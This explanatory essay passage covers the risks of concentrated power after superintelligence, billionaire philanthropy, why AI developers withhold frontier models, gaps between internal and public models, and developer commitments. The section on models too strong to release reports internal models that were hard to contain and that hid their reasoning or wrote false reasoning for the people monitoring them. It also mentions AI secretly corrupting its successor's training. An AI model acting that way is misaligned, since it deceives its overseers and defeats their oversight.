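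Herd doubts that a ruler would tell his AI to flatter him, because the ruler would remember giving the order. Herd's opponent expects rulers to want an AI that always agrees with them, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government did. That demand is good evidence that governments want obedient AI, but weaker evidence that they want to hear only good news.

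Herd's main historical example is Russian serfdom, where he thinks nobles were usually selfish rather than sadistic. He admits that he learned everything he knows about the period by asking two AI models. The example may also weaken his argument, since he says the nobles could have treated serfs better while giving up relatively little comfort. One reader commented that ordinary evil is exactly this willingness to hurt others for a small gain. Herd answered that an owner of superintelligence would have nothing to gain from hurting others, so slightly more empathy than cruelty would be enough.

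A small share could plausibly be enough to provide food and medicine, which would cost a very rich owner almost nothing. But an owner who wanted everyone to worship him or live by his religion could arrange that just as cheaply. Herd lists a ruler who wants adulation among the risks, but he thinks the ruler's meddling might be worth accepting for a world that was otherwise very good. He considers the erasure of cultures bad, though better than extinction.

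Herd and his opponent also agree about rivalry more than they first appear to. His opponent argues that if several overlords competed, the winners would be those who spent least on ordinary people. Herd agrees that competition makes rulers worse, so he would rather have one ruler, or a small cooperative group, than several rivals. If they are right, competition between AI companies could help people while the companies need customers, but harm them once the companies are fighting for control.

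### If everybody had a superintelligence

Herd thinks it would be even more dangerous to give most people AI that could seize power, invent new weapons or quickly build better AI. He compares this kind of AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. Defenders would need a way to counter every new weapon, and whoever attacked first might win. Preventing attacks would probably require watching everyone all the time, which would give the watchers the same concentrated power that sharing was supposed to prevent.

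Suppose that a billion people have such an AI and that one in ten million of them, or 100 people, want to use it for mass destruction. If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 63%. Defenders would have to stop between 99.9% and 99.99% of attacks to reduce the risk to the 1–10% that Herd gives for a single ruler.

His opponent thinks defenders could stop these attacks because they would have better technology too. One person's AI could cure a virus that someone else made in a basement, and the police could shoot down an assassin's drone. He expects ordinary people to use weaker AI mostly for self-reliance and small-scale resistance. Defenders may be able to stop many weapons, but his argument works only if they can stop all of them, and he gives no reason to think they could.

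Herd also argues that spreading power has usually gone well, citing India, where he says famines that killed millions stopped at independence. Famines on that scale had already become rare after the early 1900s, although one in Bengal in 1943 killed perhaps 2 to 3 million people. India has had serious food shortages since 1947 but nothing as deadly, and many scholars give much of the credit to elections and a free press. Independence gave Indians a government they could vote out, rather than an army each, so the example is a good argument for shared control over one powerful system but a poor one for giving everybody their own. Herd also says that a ruling group would be much better if it took direction from the public.

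Neither the ageing drug nor a supervised form of personal AI would create the danger Herd describes. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* proposes that people could use even superhuman AI medical researchers to develop drugs, as long as a central authority made sure the AI refused to design biological weapons. But the authority would decide what counted as dangerous, and a nervous ruler might include political organising.

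### Is permanent inequality acceptable if everyone is rich?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Alexander helped write it and describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, AI as capable as the best human experts takes most office jobs before 2040, and the US government pays every citizen a dividend. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

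The scenario's team worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange, so they moved the discussion of who owns space to an epilogue and a supplement. In the epilogue, people can trade their claims to space, and those who were rich before superintelligence end up with far more of it. Everyone else is still very rich by today's standards.

One critic thinks humanity would be lucky to get this future but objects to treating its permanent inequality as acceptable. Usable energy provides years of life and thinking time, so someone with 1,000 galaxies could live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. The critic sees no obvious point at which more life or thinking time stops being valuable, whereas a bigger house soon stops making its owner happier.

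That objection has little force for people who want to live in ordinary human bodies. A single star could support trillions of them for billions of years, and a galaxy has billions of stars. It matters more for people who want to expand their minds enormously or outlast the stars. The critic's more practical argument is that rich countries abolished mass famine, yet some of their citizens still die because they can't afford medicine or a home. If the ageing drug were scarce in its early years, poorer people could die of old age just before it became cheap.

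The critic also warns that if people expect wealth to become permanent when superintelligence arrives, they will take reckless risks to get rich first, and will oppose safety rules that slow them down. Two changes might prevent this:

- Everyone would get a share of space that they could not sell, pledge as security or lease for thousands of years. When Russia privatised its state companies in the 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers they could sell, and many sold them cheaply to the people who became oligarchs.
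- Governments would leave most of space unallocated and distribute it in later rounds, so that an early mistake would not last for ever. People might respond by copying themselves to claim more, so the rules would have to treat copies as one person.

The ban on sales would protect people from bad bargains and pressure to sell, but not from someone strong enough to ignore the law. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti imagines a government seizing the shares of AI-run companies. The AI systems would keep doing the same work for their new owners, and the old shareholders would have no army to stop the seizure. Founders could lose their fortunes this way as easily as anyone else, which gives them a selfish reason to want strong courts and a government that obeys their rulings.

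Property in space would be even harder to protect, because police from Earth could take thousands of years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses a solution from the *AI 2040* supplement, in which every spacecraft sent to another star carries a superintelligence that stops the colonists from seizing other people's property. Protecting everyone's property forever would require an enforcer that nobody could overrule, and whoever wrote its instructions would have more power than any owner of galaxies.

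### What the very rich give now

The best-known test of billionaires' generosity is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), from the Institute for Policy Studies, examined their record. The institute campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, but it has published its data.

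It measures how far living signers have kept the promise by dividing what they have given by the sum of their gifts and their remaining wealth. Laura and John Arnold had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left, so their score is 4.76 / 7.69, or 62%. They were the only living Americans among the original signers to have passed 50%. Of the 22 American signers who had died, 8 had met the pledge, though lawyers were still settling some of the estates.

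The living signers have not broken their promise, because they can still give the money when they die. But many are getting richer faster than they give. The 32 original American signers who were still billionaires had 166% more wealth than in 2010, after inflation, and would have had to give another $367 billion to reach half. A spokeswoman for the pledge replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential* that it had created "new norms of generosity" and raised billions.

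This record is poor against a target of 50%, but Alexander's argument requires only 1% or less. Buffett has given away 30% of his fortune and George Soros, who never signed, has given 76%, according to Forbes figures in Fortune (2026). If billionaires in a world 100 times richer were even a tenth as generous as Buffett, they would give more than 1%.

However, signers are not typical, as they make up only about 13% of American billionaires. The target is 1% of all wealth, so if only one owner in ten gave anything, each giver would have to give 10% of their wealth. Much of what billionaires donate goes to causes other than poverty.

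AI company heads Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman have signed the Giving Pledge. Amodei's 10% comes from a pledge run by the charity Giving What We Can, which normally applies to income, although Alexander describes it as a share of wealth. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If they do, they will far exceed Alexander's target for their own fortunes. None of these personal pledges obliges a company to share its technology (*What developers have promised and what could hold them to it* covers the companies' own commitments).

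The donors also keep much of the power that comes with the money. About 80% of the $206 billion given by the original American signers went to private foundations, which donors or their families often control. In 2015 Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. Facebook told investors at the time that he intended to keep a majority of the shareholder votes for the foreseeable future.

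Economic growth makes it cheaper to give people comfort, but sharing power with them requires as large a sacrifice as before. In a world a million times richer, an owner could pay for an anti-ageing drug for everyone with a tiny fraction of his wealth. He would still have to give up more than half of the votes to let other people overrule him.

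## Why AI developers release or hold back their strongest models

AI companies face a smaller version of the decision about sharing enhancement technologies each time they finish a new model. They can sell the model to everyone, offer it to a few chosen customers, or keep it for their own staff. Nobody has an intelligence treatment to withhold yet, so the closest available evidence is how companies handle *frontier models*, the most capable AI models at a given time. This evidence probably overstates how generous the owners of AI would be later, because these companies still need customers, investors and the goodwill of governments.

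### What a company gains and loses by releasing a model

A company that releases a model earns money from it, gains users and shows investors that it is keeping up with rivals. It also learns of faults that its own testers missed, because users find them. A company can earn a good reputation by either releasing a model or holding it back, and that reputation helps with hiring. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.

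Developers may hold back a model because some users will try to use it to build weapons or break into computers. Rivals can train their own models on its answers or use it to speed up their research. A release also takes up staff time and may provoke politicians.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that the disadvantages of releasing models will grow and the benefits will shrink as AI does more of the research that produces the next model. The table is based on his argument, except for the rows on investors, reputation and outside testing.

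| Effect of a release | At present | As AI speeds up AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Pays for chips and staff | Matters less than reaching superintelligence first |
| Users | Keep the company's products in demand | Take up computers that could be doing research |
| Investors | Want to see sales | May settle for evidence of a research lead |
| Reputation | Comes largely from products | Can come from scientific results instead |
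| Outside testing | Reveals faults | Reveals more serious faults, but takes longer relative to progress |
| Misuse | Already a concern | Grows with the model's abilities |
| Copying by rivals | Narrows the company's lead | Also gives rivals a better research tool |
| Staff time | A moderate cost | Each lost week costs more progress |
| Political reaction | Fairly mild | Grows if each release puts more people out of work |

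The staff time needed to release a model is easy to underestimate. Employees first have to build safeguards against misuse, design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies and deal with lawyers. They also have to train the model to do things that customers want but AI researchers don't, such as designing slides.

Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but delay its research by two weeks. If a week's lead over its rivals is worth $1 billion, the company gains $8 billion by releasing. If a week's lead is worth $6 billion, it loses $2 billion.

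Research may already be crowding out customers at Anthropic. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel, who cites a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, its AI, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates, not Anthropic's own figures. If they are roughly right, customers get less than a third of the computing power but still pay for much of the rest.

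That dependence on revenue is the main weakness in Patel's forecast, at least for the next few years. A company that stopped releasing good models would lose customers to its rivals, and would then have less money for its next round of chips. Patel's argument applies best to the company in the lead. A company that is behind is more like the ruler with no advantage in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and has to release its best model.

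### A billion users and falling prices

Developers have shared AI widely so far. In September 2026, OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Few technologies have reached so many people so soon after their invention.

Prices have also fallen steeply. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, about 750 times less.

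Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit what companies can gain by withholding their own. The best ones are mostly Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Amazon released an American one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

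Falling prices make last year's best model cheap, and open-weight developers copy what companies have already shown to be possible. This is good evidence against the fear that a few people will keep AI entirely to themselves, but much weaker evidence that they will share their strongest models. If AI research doubled in speed, a lag of a few months would leave the public twice as far behind in capability as it does now.

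### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of its Claude Mythos model on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes site. The public learned of the model a month later through a data leak. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic was "being deliberate about how we release it" because of the model's abilities, and that a small group of customers was testing it.

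In April, Anthropic gave a much stronger version, Claude Mythos Preview, to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. The members included Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Mythos could find such weaknesses and exploit them by itself, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it before attackers got anything similar. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that defenders get AI that is good at hacking before attackers do.

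The danger was probably real. Epoch AI combined several tests of hacking ability and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead. The choice of partners also fits a safety motive better than a commercial one. One partner, Google, sells competing models, though it has also invested in Anthropic. A company that cared only about its lead would have had little reason to let a rival use its best model, even for defence.

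But Anthropic alone decided whose software was important enough. Other people benefited when a partner used Mythos to fix a weakness in their phone or browser, but they could not use the model themselves. A hospital that wanted to check its own systems, for example, had to wait.

By late June, Anthropic had still not released Mythos to the public. Governments caused some of the delay in that period. The United States put export controls on Claude Fable, the counterpart of Mythos meant for general use, and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. So a gap between what a company's staff can use and what the public can use is not always the company's choice.

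Long delays have happened before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. But GPT-4 could do little of the work of building its successor, so its developers gained much less from having it early. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming tool Codex, saying that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said it had made his team so productive that they brought some plans forward by six months.

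### Models too strong to release

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

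Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous and gave no measurements, so the report is better evidence of the staff's concern than of the models' exact capabilities.

AI companies have published mathematical results from models they had not released. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Anyone can use the published theorems, but other mathematicians could not use the models to work on their own problems.

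AI companies have better tools and more computing power than their customers, as well as better models. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, points out that Alpöge worked at a company that gave him its most advanced models and tools. Companies can also run a model on far more computers than a customer could afford. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure of 10,000 times as much computing power. So a company could release the same model its staff use and still keep most of the benefit.

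Mills describes a compromise that some insiders favour, in which companies would keep their strongest models and give the public what those models produce in science, mathematics and business. This is close to what Sutskever had in mind in 2016. The public could get the ageing drug this way, but not a personal AI as good as the companies' own.

### How large the gap is

The best public data on the gap between public and internal models come from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The report's chart places both kinds of Anthropic model on the same scale, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

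Epoch AI designed the index to combine scores from many tests into one number. A single test stops being useful once every good model gets nearly full marks, whereas the index can keep rising as harder tests come in. It treats each test as an S-shaped curve, which in simplified form is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a measures how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.2, a model five points more capable scores 73% on the same test. On an easy test where the weaker model already scores 95%, the same capability gap adds only about 3 percentage points, bringing the stronger model to 98%.

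According to an online profile titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, most of them its own. As a result, outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's scores or compare them directly with the ones Epoch publishes.

In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* (2026), Brinton used METR's chart to measure the gap between the best internal model and the best public one on each day from late February to late September. He dated internal models from when most employees could use them. The best internal model was ahead by about five points on average, or by 5.4 when he accounted for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable, and by 4.5 under another assumption.

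dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, read the same chart differently. Two of the internal models shared dates with public models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent rate of improvement, 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. Five points would be about two months.

Both readings can be right. dprkay compared pairs of models from the same date, which probably came from the same original training. Brinton's average includes the months when staff had Mythos and the public had nothing like it. Brinton's figure is the better guide to how far behind the public usually was, while dprkay's shows that the gap can nearly close after a release. All these scores are uncertain, and the chart covers only one company.

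An earlier METR report looked at several companies using a different measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated about 12 hours for the best public models of early 2026 and probably 16 or more for internal ones. The estimate for public models ranged from 5 to 61 hours, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer at an 80% success rate, with about 1.5 hours for public models and 3 to 4 for internal ones.

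A two-month delay matters more when progress is faster. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At the old rate, scores rose about 2.5 points in two months. At the new rate they rise nearly 5, and if progress doubled again they would rise nearly 10.

### Making companies wait

Amodei wants legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. It would also set speed limits to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors with little human help, and let governments slow the most advanced AI development. Under one of these limits, a company would have to wait before using a newly trained model to help develop a better one, at first for 60 to 90 days and later perhaps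 for much longer.

Patel likes the idea but would start the clock later. Under his rule, no model could help build its successor until it had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release. The public version could also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that America's adversaries could not use it to catch up.

Other writers have suggested variations. Brinton would let companies use any publicly released model for research immediately. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for 10 days, perhaps rising to 90. She also mentions an AI Futures Project proposal that only AI trained at least nine months ago should help with AI research.

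Suppose a company finishes a model on day 0, files its fingerprint the same day and releases it to the public on day 120.

| Rule | First day the model may help to build its successor |
|---|---|
| No rule | Day 0 |
| annawang | Day 10 to 90 |
| Amodei | Day 60 to 90 |
| Brinton | Day 120 |
| Patel | Day 210 |
| AI Futures Project | About day 270 |

Under Amodei's rule, the company in this example could start using the model for research at least a month before anyone else could try it, and it would gain nothing by releasing sooner. Under Patel's rule, releasing the model a day sooner would let the company start using it for research a day sooner, which would partly reverse the incentive he worries about. Both rules would need inspectors inside the company, because outsiders can check whether a model is on sale but not which model the company's researchers are using.

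Patel argues mainly that building the next AI is more dangerous than anything a customer is likely to do. If the company's monitors can't catch a user who is making a bioweapon, he writes, they can't be trusted to catch AI that is secretly corrupting its successor's training. He compares keeping such a model internal to leaving a dangerous dog at home with a baby. An Anthropic spokesperson partly agreed, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

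The comparison works well for a model that nobody can control, but less well for one that does whatever its user wants. A few thousand vetted employees are much less likely to ask for a bioweapon than a billion strangers, so a model could be fairly safe to use inside the company and still be dangerous to release. Withholding it protects people from what other users might do with it, though Patel is right that this doesn't protect anyone from a model with bad aims of its own.

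*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The effect over the next few years is less clear, because a release also helps defenders and teaches society what to expect. The post says that helping rival developers may be the biggest downside of a release. It still tentatively recommends against delaying releases unless the company also slows its development and its own use of the model. According to the post, Mythos posed little risk of a global catastrophe, and Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

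AdamYedidia supports Patel's rule but questions whether ninety days of public use without incident would show that a model is safe to use for building its successor. This doubt is stronger if the public version refuses to do AI research, since users would never see how it behaves when doing the work that worries Patel most.

### Withholding for safety or for advantage

A company might keep a strong model internal for safety or to gain an advantage, so how it then uses the model is better evidence of its motive than the decision to withhold it. Suppose an outsider thinks the two motives are equally likely, and that 60% of companies worried about safety would also limit their own use of the model, compared with 10% of those seeking an advantage. The chance that the company is mainly worried about safety then rises from 50% to 86% if it limits its own use, and falls to 31% if it doesn't.

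The record on this test is mixed. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often not put safeguards on their internal models. Sottiaux's team used Astra heavily before the public could. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. The companies lost time against their rivals by doing this, so the delays are better evidence of concern than a statement would be.

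Insiders don't need exactly the same restrictions as the public. For example, a company's security team should be able to test whether a model can hack. But if a company withholds a model because nobody can control it, the company should also stop its own staff from using it for research.

Outside evaluators could check the reasons a company gives, but they have worked under tight constraints. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found them too easy to show the limit of the model's abilities. METR had ten working days of access to test Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

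METR's later study of Anthropic's research was much more thorough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR training data, interviews with researchers and test scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given access to them. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

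Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, and called the details commercially sensitive. Wanting to avoid speeding up rivals fits commercial and safety motives equally well, because faster rivals would cost Anthropic money and might also make AI development more dangerous. Cotra argues that outsiders need to see more of the evidence because there are no settled methods for judging whether AI might escape human control. If an auditor can offer only an opinion, the public cannot tell whether its work was careful.

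Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask to see the full report. Legislators could read it in confidence, so rivals would learn nothing and Anthropic would no longer decide alone what to hide.

A company could also publish in advance the conditions under which it will release a model or hold it back. This helps only if other people can tell when those conditions have been met. Anthropic's published threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is roughly that AI has doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI contributed much to the research. The company told investors before its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought METR's public findings showed that it already had. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so both positions are defensible, and Anthropic decides which one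 to act on.

An end date for restrictions would be harder to reinterpret. President Clinton set one for the deliberate errors in GPS and then ended them early, but Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos had no public end date. Because a fixed date could force a company to release a dangerous model, the company would need a way to ask for more time. An auditor or regulator should decide whether to grant it, since the company would profit from every extra month.

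## What developers have promised and what could hold them to it

None of the leading developers' main commitments promises anyone an ageing drug or an intelligence treatment, so the evidence has to come from broader promises about the benefits of AI. The value of any such promise depends on whether it offers products, income, use or control, who gets them and when, and who can enforce or change it. Anthropic, for example, decides for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. A promise to share enhancement technologies would be worth little if the developer alone could decide whether its conditions had been met.

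### OpenAI's Charter and profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its 2018 Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and not to help anyone "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

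The Charter does not entitle anyone to a particular product, payment or vote. OpenAI wrote it and can change it, and a member of the public who felt left out could not sue over it. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* still describes the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

The profit cap was much more specific. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company to raise money and limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit. But the people who had agreed on the cap could also agree to loosen it. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

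OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in October 2025. It became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits, and gave its investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

To see what the nonprofit gained and lost, suppose that the investors' capped claims added up to $500 billion, and ignore the right to extra shares.

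| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | Nothing | $104 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit's 26% stake is worth more to it than the old cap on investor profits if OpenAI becomes a very large company, but much less if OpenAI captures a large part of the world economy, the situation the cap was meant for. The stake can also shrink if OpenAI sells new shares to investors.

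Outsiders gained some power to enforce OpenAI's promises. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions to the restructuring, including a requirement that directors put the mission ahead of profit in safety and security decisions. The Foundation appoints the company's board and can remove its members, though at first the two boards had almost the same members. The Foundation also said it would spend an initial $25 billion on curing diseases and protecting against AI's risks. This is probably the commitment most relevant to the ageing drug, but the Foundation chooses what to fund and has not promised a price.

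The right to remove managers may also be weaker than it looks. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its main investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without the staff who wanted him back.

### A public wealth fund and a right to AI

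OpenAI made more detailed proposals in a 13-page paper in April 2026. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested taxes on automated labour and a public wealth fund paid for partly by AI companies, according to The Next Web (2026). The fund would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI brings. On its web page for the paper, OpenAI (2026) describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine or challenge them. So the paper advises governments and does not oblige OpenAI to pay anything.

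The fund came closer to a real offer in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government 5% of its shares. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) says that other leading AI companies would also give 5%, and that the fund might pay yearly dividends like Alaska's oil fund. Rival companies had not said whether they supported the idea, and it would probably need an act of Congress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* says the donation would be between 1% and 5%, and that OpenAI had discussed it with the White House for over a year.

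At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, each person would get $5. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, the fund would need about $8.6 trillion, so the companies that each gave it 5% would have to be worth about $170 trillion together, which is more than the world now produces in a year. The fund would add much to people's incomes only if AI made these companies far richer than any company has been, though that is also when people would most need the money.

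Once the government owned the shares, OpenAI could not take them back. People would then depend on the government, rather than OpenAI, for their payments. Alaska's constitution protects the capital of its oil fund but not the yearly dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court upheld the cut. A national fund would need stronger protection for the payments, especially if the people receiving them had no other income. Even if the fund's shares carried votes, a 5% stake would be too small to outvote the other shareholders.

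OpenAI's paper also proposes a "right to AI". The company's head of policy had argued in August 2025, in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, that other rights will flow from access to AI. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* lists schools, workers, small businesses and underserved communities among those who should get affordable access. OpenAI's paper compares this access to literacy, electricity and the internet.

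A right to AI could give people less than the comparison with electricity and literacy suggests. A poor household uses less electricity than the owner of the power station, but it gets the same kind. With a right to AI, that household could still have a much weaker model than the developer's own staff use. Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* describes the bargain as universal access to "ordinary AI" alongside narrow controls on the strongest systems. Literacy also stays with a person for life, whereas a developer can close an account. A right to AI would be closer to literacy if it let people keep a copy of a good open-weight model and gave them the hardware to run it.

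### Anthropic's constitution, trust and flotation

Anthropic's commitments are mainly about control. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to shape the model's behavior. Under it, Claude should refuse to help any person or group concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Like Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help with a coup, and it wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands".

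Claude has to judge for itself whether a use of power is legitimate. The constitution suggests asking whether someone is gaining power by fair methods such as winning elections or making better products, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. It forbids Claude from ever helping with the most extreme seizures of power.

If the training works, it could make a coup harder, but it would do much less to make anyone share an enhancement. A company that invented the ageing drug and sold it only to billionaires would be using its property legally, and Claude might have no reason to refuse to help. Anthropic also wrote the constitution and can change it. The constitution applies to the general-access Claude models but not to some specialised ones.

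Anthropic's legal structure is meant to limit its owners' power. Like OpenAI, the company is a public benefit corporation. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. But Anthropic says a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which made its public purpose easier to enforce in one respect. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public purpose. They need at least 2% of the shares in a private company, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. For a company worth $2 trillion, a listing would therefore reduce the holding needed to sue from $40 billion to $2 million.

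Such a case might still fail. Directors have wide legal discretion to decide what balance is fair, and a patient who can't get a drug has no right to sue unless he also owns enough shares. Securities law gives investors a separate claim if a company misleads them, but Anthropic has been careful to warn them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Anthropic's leaked prospectus as saying its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

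A listing also exposes a company to investors who mostly want a return. Even if they can't outvote the founders, they can sell their shares, and a falling price would hurt founders and employees whose wealth is in the same stock. That makes expensive generosity harder, but it also gives the company more reason to sell the ageing drug widely.

Dario Amodei has gone further in his essays than his company has in its legal documents. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) compares today's fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose wealth equalled about 2% of American output. By the time of the essay, the richest person had already passed that share, and Amodei expects AI to produce much larger fortunes. He favours progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and warns other billionaires that they will get a badly designed tax unless they help to design a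 good one.

In June, Amodei (2026) argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should test frontier models as they test aircraft, and block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. Such rules could stop his own company, Anthropic, from releasing a product. At the same time, Anthropic published a proposed testing law and a policy framework for people who lose their jobs to AI, and promised substantial financial backing for both. A company head who asks for taxes and inspections is more believable than one who asks for trust, but asking carries little risk until a legislature is about to agree.

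### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google's 2018 AI Principles listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue, such as weapons. Google deleted the list in February 2025, and nobody outside the company could stop it. The founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind has still shared valuable products without a binding promise to do so, including free predictions of the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which help biologists develop drugs.

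In July 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that "personal superintelligence" should be broadly available to guard against a future in which a handful of companies and governments have control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A year earlier he had written that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open-source, so Meta's promise that people can use its AI does not imply that they will control it. Zuckerberg has most of the shareholder votes and could change either policy himself.

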